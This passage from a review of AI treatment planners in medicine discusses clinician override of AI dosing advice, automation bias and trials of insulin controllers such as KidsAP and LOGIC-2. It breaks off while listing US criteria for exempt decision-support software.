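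Some of these forms can be much more common than others. Staff at Christchurch Hospital accepted almost all of STAR's insulin doses, but clinicians had set a different glucose target in more than a third of treatment episodes. Counting only rejected doses would have missed most of the disagreement.

### The argument from override

The case for relying on override, which also underlies legal duties of human oversight, is that a bad plan does no harm if a clinician stops it. This requires four things to be true:

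1. The clinician notices that the plan is wrong.
2. The clinician knows something that the model does not, and so can choose a better treatment.
3. The clinician has time to act before the plan does harm.
4. The clinician is free to act.

All four have to hold for the same patient at the same time. If each held in 90 percent of the cases where the previous ones held, override would stop only about 66 percent of harmful plans ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$).

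### Do physicians notice unsafe advice?

The 2022 safety study of the AI Clinician counted hazardous choices in old records. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians would stop such choices. They put 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

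Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen and could then revise the doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and told participants that the software had done well on old records but had not been tested prospectively. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme underdoses or overdoses, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

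| | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 76 | 152 |
| Physician would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Physician wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
| Average change in the physician's noradrenaline dose | 0.08 µg/kg/min | 0.01 µg/kg/min |
| Average change in the physician's fluid dose | 40 mL/h | 80 mL/h |

Festor and colleagues report in their abstract that clinicians rejected 92 percent of unsafe advice, but this figure includes physicians who did not stop the advice and only asked for a senior opinion. They assume that the senior would usually have stopped it. Without that assumption, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

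Nothing the team measured reliably predicted which physicians would stop unsafe advice. Physicians with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79 percent of it and more senior physicians 83 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experience with AI made no measurable difference, and neither did the distance between a physician's first dose and the group average. With only 38 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. Junior physicians did, however, ask for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for seniors. If those requests count as successes, juniors caught 94 percent of unsafe advice and seniors 91 percent.

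The noradrenaline figures suggest that advice can influence physicians even when they would stop it. After unsafe advice, physicians changed their own doses by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min. In the subgroup with eye-tracking data, a physician's first dose typically differed from the group average by only half that much.

Physicians might catch fewer unsafe recommendations on a real ward than they did in the study. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the team had chosen them so that most intensive-care specialists would object. Participants had no time pressure, and a third of the advice they saw was unsafe, which may have kept them alert. They had also committed to their own dose before seeing the recommendation, which gave them something to compare it with. Physicians lose that comparison when software shows its advice first.

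### Automation bias

Participants were much worse at detecting errors in experiments where the errors were less obvious. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output without checking it, leads to two kinds of mistake. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls them commission errors (following wrong advice) and omission errors (failing to act because the system gave no prompt).

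*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment on commission errors in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers, so experience reduced these errors but did not prevent them. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than in a system that a hospital would use, and the readings had no consequences for patients.

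Omission errors are harder to prevent by override, because there is no recommendation to reject. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined the same images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small, and its test set contained unusually many AI errors. But clinicians could easily make the same mistake with a planner, because software that can only recommend fluid and vasopressor doses will never prompt anyone to look for bleeding.

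Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. After adjustment, that group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. All participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

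Clinicians' stated trust is also a poor predictor of what they will do. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

### Whether explanations help

Software could explain its recommendations so that clinicians can spot faulty reasoning. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the physicians in the simulated ward looked. The screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most influential readings, and the three most influential training examples.

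Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the increase went to the recommendation. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to confirm with 19 participants. In the full study, physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice. They apparently judged the dose against their own expectations and did not investigate why the software had recommended it.

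Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at the explanations. Developers who rely on questionnaires could therefore conclude that an explanation works when clinicians hardly use it.

The study can't show whether explanations changed any decisions, because no physician worked without them. Each patient's explanations were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so physicians could not use them to tell which it was. A separate experiment with written cases, cited in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, found that explanations did not fully offset the harm from a biased model.

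Even an accurate explanation can mislead if the patient model is wrong. In the earlier example of hidden confounding, the planner withholds the drug because treated patients died almost twice as often. An explanation that gave this reason would be accurate, but a clinician would have to know about the confounding to see the error.

### What the clinician knows that the model doesn't

Override works best when the clinician has information that the record lacks. In the confounding example, the planner withholds the drug from all 1,000 patients and 300 die. Suppose clinicians recognise the sicker patients and give the drug to 80 percent of them, or 400 people. Deaths among the sicker patients fall from 200 to 160, and total deaths from 300 to 260.

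Many overrides have a weaker basis. *Glucose control in intensive care* describes a model-predictive system that advised nurses on insulin in two intensive-care units. The nurses changed 59 of its 3,285 recommendations, lowering 54 of them. Their main reasons included the size of the proposed change and simple unease about the rate. Unease may reflect a real problem that a nurse can't put into words, but it may also mean only that the dose was unfamiliar.

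Unusual recommendations are particularly hard to judge in sepsis. In the simulated ward, physicians with the same information chose widely different doses, so a recommendation that looks unusual could be a dangerous error or an improvement on current practice. If clinicians reject every dose that differs from their own, the planner can't improve treatment, and if they accept every dose, they provide no protection. Festor and colleagues raise the same dilemma but offer no test to distinguish errors from improvements. They avoided it in their experiment by using doses that most specialists would consider wrong.

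### Time and attention

In the simulated ward, each case took an average of 5.4 minutes, including assessing the patient. Reviewing six recommendations a day from a sepsis planner would therefore take a physician about half an hour per patient. At that pace, reviewing an insulin controller's 288 daily decisions would take almost 26 hours.

Staff can also act too late because a measurement is delayed. *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control* analysed 4,588 intensive-care patients whose insulin doses came from a software calculator. They had 254 episodes of severely low glucose, and a delayed measurement contributed to 170 of them. In those 170 episodes, nurses could have changed the dose but had no current reading to show that they should.

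Frequent false alarms also take up clinicians' attention. An external evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score used in hundreds of US hospitals, covered 38,455 hospital stays. Sánchez reports that about 88 percent of the model's alerts were false and that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. A clinician would have to check about eight alerts to find one real case. Alert fatigue occurs when staff see so many unhelpful alerts that they stop responding properly. The evaluation didn't measure fatigue, but it shows how a system can create the conditions for it. A planner that asks for confirmation too often carries the same risk.

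A system may also take more effort to use than it saves. Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, had 12 specialists in childhood diabetes manage a simulated case of diabetic ketoacidosis with a GPT-4 chatbot that had access to treatment guidelines. On a scale from minus 3 to plus 3, the specialists rated the chatbot minus 1.2 for efficiency and minus 1.1 for dependability. In interviews, they said they had to filter and check its long answers while treating the child.

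These results are evidence that expert users found this chatbot burdensome. Monzani and colleagues also claim that it increased cognitive load, but they had no comparison group working without it and did not report data on treatment errors, response times or override rates. The participants had helped write the Italian guidelines on the condition, so they needed less help than most doctors would. Because the chatbot relied on typed data, unlike a planner that receives readings automatically, the study provides little evidence about the safety of planners.

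How much work a system seems to save also depends on the ward. Among nurses who answered a questionnaire about the model-predictive insulin system, 11 of 33 in Graz said it reduced their workload, but only 1 of 18 in Zurich did.

### Freedom to act

Staff can override a system only if the hospital lets them. *Nurse-led implementation of an insulin-infusion protocol in a general intensive care unit* describes a unit that at first treated its insulin protocol as binding. After several patients had low glucose, the unit began treating the protocol as a guide and encouraged nurses to compare it with their own assessment.

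Colleagues can also influence the decision. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse in the simulated ward tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, dropped their objection and let the unsafe advice go ahead. The experiment did not test pressure from a senior colleague, which may be harder to resist. Junior physicians also relied heavily on second opinions, which may be hard to get at night.

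Fear of legal consequences can push clinicians toward either accepting or overriding a recommendation. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. A short written reason for the decision protects the clinician in both cases, and reviewers can learn from it.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who can catch a system's errors when a hospital introduces it may lose that ability after years of relying on it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study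 was not randomised, so differences between the patients in the two periods could explain some of the decline.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. The confidence interval is consistent with a final rate of about 23 to 31 percent, so a moderate loss remains possible. The less experienced doctors improved while using AI but kept no clear benefit afterwards, though three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

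The Norwegian trial is prospective and follows each doctor over time, so it weakens the case that skills fade quickly. But neither study concerns drug dosing, and both cover much less time than a career. Nurses who accept 99.5 percent of insulin recommendations get little practice at choosing a dose themselves. Sánchez proposes regular checks of how well clinicians perform without AI, although nobody has yet shown that they improve safety.

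### Overriding good advice

Clinicians also reject good recommendations. The clearest evidence is a randomised trial of LOGIC-Insulin, *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*. Staff rarely made major changes to the software's advice, doing so 147 times in a group of 777 patients, or at 0.7 percent of glucose measurements. The trial report classes only 14 of those changes as justified, two of which were made to avoid low glucose.

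Override rates also vary widely between hospitals that use similar software. In *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*, nurses changed 23 of 194 recommendations, or 12 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent in Christchurch. Fifteen of the 23 changes lowered the insulin dose, which can leave glucose high for longer.

A high override rate doesn't mean greater safety. In the simulated ward, physicians stopped about 63 unsafe and 44 safe recommendations, so about four in ten overrides rejected safe advice, even though unsafe advice was unusually common. If only 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians stopped safe and unsafe ones at the same rates as in the simulation, they would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. Override would then be worthwhile only if stopping an unsafe recommendation prevented, on average, at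 least 35 times as much harm as rejecting a safe one caused. That is plausible if the unsafe doses are extreme and the physicians' own doses are about as good as the safe advice, but it becomes less plausible as the system improves.

A hospital can't judge safety from the override rate alone. Staff may rarely override the system because its advice is good or because they have stopped checking it, and they may override it often because the advice is bad or because they distrust it. To distinguish these cases, reviewers have to examine a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations.

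### What overrides do to the evidence

Once clinicians can override a system, the treatment that patients receive comes from both. Zhao calls this a joint human–AI policy. If the system recommends one treatment in each state, the joint policy is

$$\pi_{\text{given}}(a \mid s,z) = \big[1 - o(s,z)\big]\,\pi_{\text{system}}(a \mid s) + o(s,z)\,\pi_{\text{clinician}}(a \mid s,z)$$

Here $s$ is the recorded state, $z$ is what the clinician can see but the record omits, and $o$ is the probability of an override. $\pi_{\text{clinician}}$ describes what clinicians choose when they override. These choices may differ from what they would have done without the system, since physicians in the simulated ward changed their own doses in 46 percent of cases after seeing the advice. Good results for the joint policy therefore don't show that the system would be safe alone, and an off-policy estimate for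 the system alone doesn't predict how patients will do when clinicians can override it.

Retraining on the new records can make the system worse, even if the overrides helped patients. In the example above, clinicians gave the drug to 400 of the 500 sicker patients, against the planner's advice, and prevented 40 deaths. The records then change as follows:

| | Records before the planner | Records with overrides |
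|---|---|---|
| Died with the drug | 168 of 500 (33.6%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Died without the drug | 90 of 500 (18%) | 100 of 600 (16.7%) |

Only the sicker patients now receive the drug, so it looks more harmful in the records than before. If a planner is retrained on these records, the clinicians' correct overrides will strengthen its recommendation to withhold the drug.

The opposite problem arises when clinicians accept almost every recommendation. If they follow 99.5 percent, they depart from the system's advice in only about 50 of 10,000 decisions. Those few cases provide little evidence about whether another dose would have been better, and the clinicians probably had unusual reasons for choosing differently. The system then has almost no data that could correct its mistakes.

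### What an override log should contain

A log can reduce these problems if it records enough about each decision. The Liège pilot offers a simple starting point, a table that sets the recommended insulin rate and measurement interval beside what the nurse chose. Zhao adds how the system presents its advice, how long the clinician takes to respond and whether the case goes to someone more senior. A useful log would include:

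- the recommended treatment, the treatment ordered and the treatment that the patient actually received, with times
- the software version and the readings it used, including their age
- what the screen showed, whether anyone opened it and how long they took to respond
- the form of override and, for a pause or a new target, when it ended
- the clinician's role and any request for a second opinion
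- the reason, such as a wrong reading, a bedside finding that the record lacks, the patient's wishes or disagreement about the dose
- the patient's later readings and outcome

The log has to cover accepted recommendations too. In the drug example, suppose clinicians write "looks sicker than the readings suggest" only when they override. The log identifies the 400 sicker patients who received the drug but not the 100 who didn't, so the planner still has no fair comparison group. If clinicians instead rate every patient's severity before they see the recommendation, the planner can compare treated and untreated patients who were equally ill. The ratings take time, but they make clinicians form their own view of the patient first, as the physicians in the simulated ward did.

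## What trials in patients have shown

A trial tests a planner together with its limits, its fallback mode and the people who can overrule it, so the result may not hold if a hospital changes one part. Zhao argues that systems should require more evidence the more immediate and irreversible their actions are, so a pump that acts alone needs more testing than a screen that gives advice.

### From old records to routine use

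Existing records don't include any patients treated by the new system. Simulated patients partly fill this gap by letting researchers test how the planner's safety limits affect dosing when a meal goes unreported or a sensor reads too low. However, these tests can only reveal problems that the simulation's equations represent.

In silent running, the software receives live patient data and calculates its recommendations, but nobody sees them and usual care continues. This exposes faults that don't appear in cleaned records, such as blood results that arrive an hour late or a feeding rate that nobody entered. It also tests the software's forecasts on current patients. It can't test the recommended treatment, because clinicians still choose what each patient receives.

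Silent running can even make a harmful planner look good. In the earlier example of hidden confounding, the planner would withhold a helpful drug from all 1,000 patients. If it ran silently, clinicians would make the same choice for 500 patients without seeing its advice, and 18 percent of those patients would die. Clinicians would give the drug to the other 500, of whom 33.6 percent would die. A hospital that compared the two groups would conclude that following the planner saves lives.

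In a supervised trial, a small number of patients receive the planner's doses while staff watch and can step in. Researchers see for the first time whether the doses have the predicted effect and how staff respond to the screen and alarms. If there is no comparison group, they can't tell whether the patients would have done as well without the planner.

A randomised trial assigns patients randomly to the planner or to usual care, which balances hidden differences between the groups. In the example, 30 percent of patients would die with the planner and 25.8 percent with usual care. A trial would need about 1,800 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. In a stable condition such as diabetes, a crossover trial needs far fewer patients, because each one tries both treatments in random order and serves as their own comparison. A micro-randomised trial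 randomises each of many small interventions, such as whether a phone sends a reminder. Zhao points out that randomising this rapidly would be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

Even a large trial covers selected patients for a limited time, so rare harms may appear only in routine use. Zhao recommends monitoring the doses the system gives, outcomes in different groups of patients, overrides and data quality. If any of these changes substantially, the hospital should review the system, return to an earlier version or test it again.

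### Simulated patients with type 1 diabetes

The UVA/Padova simulator uses equations to model how insulin and meals change glucose in a set of virtual patients who respond differently. A controller receives simulated sensor readings and returns doses, and the simulator calculates how glucose changes. The FDA accepts the simulator in place of animal trials, so a controller can reach its first trial in people sooner, but a good result in simulation isn't enough to approve a controller.

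Naik and colleagues used it for stress tests, which they compare to the tests developers show regulators before a first trial in people. They ran the Bern controller through nine scenarios with errors such as background insulin set 25 percent too high or too low, miscounted carbohydrates and late meal announcements. Average time in the target range varied from 75.1 to 92.8 percent, so the result depends heavily on which mistakes the designers expect users to make.

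The sepsis studies often test a planner inside the same patient model it plans with. The Bern team avoided this weakness. Its controller plans with the Hovorka equations, while the simulator uses different ones, so the test includes some mismatch between the controller's model and the simulated patient. But the team tested only ten virtual adults. Virtual patients also behave only as programmed, and a standard scenario would not include a parent who silences an alarm and goes back to sleep. Frost and colleagues had to modify the simulator just to vary the time between insulin decisions.

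### Closed-loop insulin for very young children

Young children with type 1 diabetes are hard to treat because their need for insulin varies a lot, they eat and move unpredictably, and they often don't notice when their glucose is low. *A Randomized Closed-loop Trial in Very Young Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (Ware, Allen and colleagues, 2022) reports the KidsAP trial, which tested a model predictive controller in this group. The trial accepted children aged 1 to 7, but the youngest participant was 2.3 years old.

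Seventy-four children at seven centres in four European countries used the closed-loop system for 16 weeks and a pump with a glucose sensor for another 16, in random order. They had the same sensor, pump and phone app, CamAPS FX, in both periods. The only planned difference was that the app adjusted insulin automatically during the closed-loop period.

| | Closed loop | Sensor and pump only |
|---|---|---|
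| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL (mean) | 71.6% | 62.9% |
| – by day | 66.2% | 61.1% |
| – by night | 82.2% | 66.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL (median) | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| – by day | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| – by night | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Glycated haemoglobin at the end (mean) | 6.6% | 7.0% |

The adjusted gain in time in range was 8.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 7.4 to 9.9), or about two hours a day. Glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the preceding weeks, also improved. Most of the benefit came at night, when there are no meals to handle and parents most fear low blood glucose.

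Ware and colleagues conclude that the closed-loop system did not increase time with low glucose. This is true over the whole day, but with the system, lows were less common at night and more common during the day. The trial report includes no statistical test for this pattern, so it could be partly chance. If it is real, the controller moved some of the risk from the hours when parents are asleep to the hours when someone is likely to be watching, which many families would accept.

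### A seizure after three hours of alarms

One child had severe hypoglycemia during the closed-loop period, and none did during the other period. The parents had set the child's night-time glucose target to 80 mg/dL without consulting the clinic. One night, the app sounded a low-glucose alarm every five minutes for three hours. The parents acknowledged the alarms but did not treat the low glucose, and the child had a seizure.

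Ware and colleagues write that the system "functioned as intended", which is a fair description of the controller but less so of the safeguards around it. According to *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of commercial systems, the app's default target is 104 mg/dL and users can choose any value from 80 to 200. The parents had chosen the lowest target available, and nobody at the clinic had to approve it. The child was already spending 15 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL, about three times the median in the trial. A higher minimum target at night, or a block on lowering the target for a child who spent that much time below 70, would have been a hard limit that didn't depend on anyone waking up. The alarm gave the parents plenty of time, so more warning would probably not have helped.

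The trial was too small to show whether closed-loop control makes severe low blood sugar more or less common. One event in about 24 person-years of use gives a rate of 4.1 per 100 person-years, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.1 to 23. If the true rate without automation were 4 and automation doubled it, a trial would need nearly 600 person-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

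### The people around the controller

Families in the KidsAP trial had a lot of support. *Parents' views about healthcare professionals having real‐time remote access*, an interview study linked to the trial, reports that staff contacted parents a day after each period began, again one or two days later, after a week, and then every month. Parents could also call a helpline at any hour. They made 178 unscheduled contacts during the closed-loop period, compared with 119 during the other period. There were more questions about managing diabetes (76 compared with 52) and more device problems (63 compared with 47).

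The main report calls the control algorithm proprietary and does not list its internal dose limits. The protections it describes depend mostly on people: training, alarms at thresholds that the family chose, and caregivers and clinicians who could change the insulin settings. Before randomisation, families also had to show that they could use the devices safely during a run-in of two to four weeks. Seven of the 81 enrolled children withdrew during the run-in. A clinic that provides the same app without a run-in or a helpline may get worse results.

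KidsAP also leaves open how much of the benefit comes from planning, because it measured the effect of automation as a whole. In the control period, the pump delivered preset background insulin. Ware and colleagues note that a simpler feature, which stops insulin when it predicts low blood glucose, already improves glucose control modestly in children. Comparing the planner with a pump that has this feature, or with a controller that has no patient model, would isolate the value of planning.

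### Other trials and routine use of the Cambridge system

KidsAP followed earlier studies of the same algorithm. *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a review, describes a randomised trial in 86 children and adults whose glucose was poorly controlled at the start. Over 12 weeks, the closed loop increased time in range and, unlike in KidsAP, reduced time with low glucose. Ware and colleagues suggest that European centres set strict targets for young children, which would explain why low glucose was common in their trial under both treatments.

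An earlier study in children aged 2 to 7 tested whether diluted insulin would make the closed loop safer, since small children need tiny doses that a pump may deliver less precisely. Time in range was 72 percent with diluted insulin and 70 percent with standard-strength insulin, and diluted insulin had no safety benefit. The KidsAP team could therefore use standard-strength insulin, which is simpler for families.

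*Closed-loop therapy* reports that people using CamAPS FX in routine care had an average of 73 percent of readings in range and a median of 2.3 percent below it. These figures are close to the trial results, which is reassuring. However, the analysis was retrospective and had no comparison group, so it can't show how the same people would have done with an ordinary pump.

A newer trial tested a controller with more authority. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a crossover trial in 24 people aged 13 to 19 whose glucose was above target. The system, CamAPS HX, also uses model predictive control but needs no carbohydrate counts or meal announcements. The user can still make the algorithm's insulin delivery temporarily stronger or weaker with two optional overrides, "Boost" and "Ease Off".

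Removing meal announcements makes planning harder. The controller detects a meal only when glucose starts to rise, and insulin from a pump takes most of an hour to be absorbed. It therefore has to give more insulin late, when an excessive dose is harder to correct. The trial paired the closed loop with a faster-acting insulin, which shortens the absorption delay, and compared it with each participant's usual pump therapy. For participants who normally used a slower insulin, both the insulin and the method of controlling the dose changed, so either could explain a better result.

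### Does LOGIC-Insulin plan with a patient model?

In intensive care, the most thoroughly tested example is LOGIC-Insulin, software that advises nurses on insulin doses. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* describes its core as an adaptive patient model that uses the patient's profile, glucose readings, past insulin doses, steroids and nutrition. The software also predicts the effect of future disturbances. *Traversing the valley of glycemic control despair*, a commentary, calls the method model predictive control. LOGIC-Insulin is therefore a model-based planner, although the trial report doesn't give its planning horizon or the objective it optimises.

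Nurses enter the nutrition data, confirm each dose and can overrule it. A related system, described in *Space GlucoseControl with the incorporated enhanced model predictive control algorithm* (Amrein, Ellmerer and colleagues, 2011), reduces the need for manual entries. Its single unit is connected to one insulin pump and two nutrition pumps, which could let the controller detect when feeding stops.

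Van Herpe, Mesotten and colleagues (2013), in *LOGIC-Insulin Algorithm–Guided Versus Nurse-Directed Blood Glucose Control During Critical Illness*, first compared the software with nurses at a single centre in Leuven, Belgium. A second trial, LOGIC-2, then randomised 1,550 patients in three Belgian and Dutch hospitals. Both groups in each hospital had the same glucose target, so the trial tested who chose the doses and when to measure:

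| | Software | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of time in target range | 67.0% | 47.1% |
| Average glucose | 111 mg/dL | 119 mg/dL |
| Patients with glucose below 40 mg/dL | 7 of 777 | 9 of 773 |
| Readings below 70 mg/dL | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Average time between measurements | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| New infections in intensive care | 104 | 117 |
| Deaths within 90 days | 91 | 89 |

The software clearly controlled glucose better than nurses did, without increasing severe hypoglycemia. Some of the improvement may come from more frequent measurement, since the software scheduled about ten readings a day and nurses took about eight. That still counts in the system's favor because scheduling measurements is part of its job, but nurses might have achieved some of the same improvement by measuring as often.

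The planner's advantage in this trial also depended partly on local nursing practice. In Leuven, whose practice the developers had built into the software, average glucose was 106 mg/dL with the software and 109 with nurses. In Amsterdam, where the target range was wider, it was 134 with the software and 150 with nurses. Mild hypoglycemia was more common with the software than with nurses in Hasselt, the third hospital, but less common in Leuven.

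The protocol required staff to stop insulin control in either group after repeated episodes of severely low glucose, or if glucose stayed above 180 mg/dL with insulin at its maximum rate. No patient met these conditions. For 80 of the 777 patients in the software group, staff went more than eight hours without using the software. The analysis rightly keeps these patients in the software group, because such gaps would also occur in routine care.

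### Better glucose control without fewer deaths

In LOGIC-2, the software improved a measured variable but not the patients' outcomes. Deaths, infections, length of stay and quality of life were similar in the two groups, though the trial was too small to settle whether they differed. The table of outcomes also contains an error. It lists 84 hospital deaths with nurses and 72 with the software, but the percentages beside them fit only if the two groups are swapped. Whichever group had more deaths, the difference could easily be due to chance.

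Among patients who arrived with sepsis, 20 percent of the 129 assigned to the software and 33 percent of the 102 assigned to nurses developed a new infection. This finding is fragile because the researchers tested several subgroups without correcting for the number of tests, and the two groups were uneven in size. They found a similar difference among patients who arrived with any infection, but that adds little independent support because most of the septic patients presumably belong to that group too.

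TGC-fast was designed to test whether tight glucose control benefits patients. Its protocol, *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, describes conflicting results from earlier trials. In three trials at Leuven, lowering glucose to normal reduced deaths and complications. A large trial across many hospitals then found more deaths with tight control, which the protocol attributes to low glucose. Critics blamed inaccurate measurements and sudden large insulin doses. The trials also differed in feeding, as patients in Leuven had received early intravenous nutrition, which raises glucose and which hospitals have since largely abandoned.

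TGC-fast therefore combined a careful protocol with modern feeding. It randomised patients in Belgian intensive-care units to tight or liberal glucose control. In the tight group, LOGIC-Insulin advised nurses on how to keep glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL. In the liberal group, staff gave insulin only when glucose exceeded 215 mg/dL and then aimed for 180 to 215, using a simple alert that did not calculate doses. In both groups, regardless of any software, staff had to measure glucose in arterial blood while an arterial line was in place and give insulin only as a continuous infusion into a central vein, not in single large doses. They could overrule the advice in either group.

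The 2023 results showed no difference in mortality or in how long patients needed intensive care. This fits the view that early feeding explains the benefit in the first trials and that poor protocols explain the later harm, but it doesn't prove either.

TGC-fast tested the target, although its two groups also used different software, so its result does not show that the planner failed. LOGIC-2 had already shown that the software was better than nurses at reaching the target when both aimed for the same one. Together, the trials show that a planner can meet its objective without helping the patient, because the objective itself may be wrong.

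No one could have learned this from the old records. Intensive-care patients with high glucose die more often, but the sickest patients also resist insulin the most, so high glucose may be a sign of severe illness rather than a cause of death. This is the same problem as hidden confounding, but it affects a whole treatment goal. Planners rewarded for lowering lactate in sepsis run the same risk, as does software that brings a drug to its target concentration, if the target has not been shown to help.

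### Why trials of benefit are so much larger

Researchers can detect better control in far fewer patients than they need to detect a benefit. The planned sizes of these trials show how large the gap is:

| Trial | Difference the researchers wanted to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| KidsAP | 5 percentage points more time in range | 65 |
| LOGIC-2 | 5 percentage points more time in range | 1,414 |
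| LOGIC-2 | Mild lows in 20% of patients instead of 27% | 1,538 |
| TGC-fast | One day's difference in the need for intensive care, or a 1.5% rise in hospital deaths | 9,230 |

KidsAP needed so few children because each tried both treatments and contributed months of readings. One reading every five minutes for 16 weeks gives about 32,000 per child. LOGIC-2 was designed to detect the same improvement but compared different patients, who typically stayed in the study for two days. In a comparison of deaths, each patient contributes only one outcome and most patients in either group survive, so distinguishing a modest difference from chance takes thousands of patients.

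Manufacturers can therefore show good glucose control long before anyone knows whether patients live longer. In type 1 diabetes, this is a reasonable basis for treatment, because the body makes too little insulin and undoubtedly needs it replaced. Ware and colleagues also speculate that the closed loop could protect young children's developing brains, since other research links high glucose to slower brain growth. But KidsAP did not test the children's brain development, and 16 weeks would have been too short to show an effect.

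### Why insulin planners reached patients before sepsis planners

An insulin controller uses glucose readings, which a sensor can take every few minutes. Physiologists have known for a century that insulin lowers glucose, and each dose takes effect within hours, so developers can soon see when a forecast is wrong. If automation stops, the pump can return to a preset rate. Developers could therefore find errors early, first in simulation and then in short trials with a few people.

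Insulin dosing in intensive care is an intermediate case between diabetes and sepsis. Nurses measure glucose every two or three hours and the effect of insulin is well understood, so software could control glucose well. But the right glucose target was uncertain, and testing one took a trial planned for more than 9,000 patients.

Sepsis planners lack most of these advantages. The planners described earlier are designed to improve survival, which is known only at the end, although blood pressure responds quickly to a vasopressor and can be monitored continuously. Clinicians still disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give, and there is no safe default dose to return to. Crossover trials aren't possible either, because a patient can't go through the same episode of sepsis twice.

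Research on sepsis planners is still mostly retrospective. Zhao writes that acute care researchers commonly train a policy on one or two databases and then compare estimated returns. In the 2025 simulated ward study, the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so the study tested physicians and not a planner. Fan and colleagues write that stronger claims about medical world models require, among other things, prospective evaluation at several centres with outcomes that matter to patients.

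A trial would be feasible if the published estimates were close to correct. In the AI Clinician's records, 22.5 percent of patients died. MedDreamer's estimated relative reduction in mortality of 20.86 percent would lower that to 17.8 percent, and a randomised trial would need about 1,150 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. For comparison, LOGIC-2 recruited 1,550 patients at three hospitals in ten months. If the true reduction were 2 percentage points, the trial would need about 6,600 patients in each group.

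Developers could also start with a narrower task, such as only keeping blood pressure at a target chosen by a clinician. A planner for this task could go through the same stages as an insulin controller, with short trials that measure time in range and episodes of low pressure. Good results would show that the planner controls blood pressure safely, but whether the target is right for the patient would remain a separate question, as it was for glucose.

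## What regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom expect

How much testing a planner gets before it reaches patients depends largely on what regulators require of its maker. In the United States, the first question is whether the software is a medical device, because the law exempts some software that advises health professionals.

### The US line between devices and exempt advice

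The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, so its makers can sell it without FDA authorisation. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria, all of which concern what the maker intends it to do:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements.
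2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
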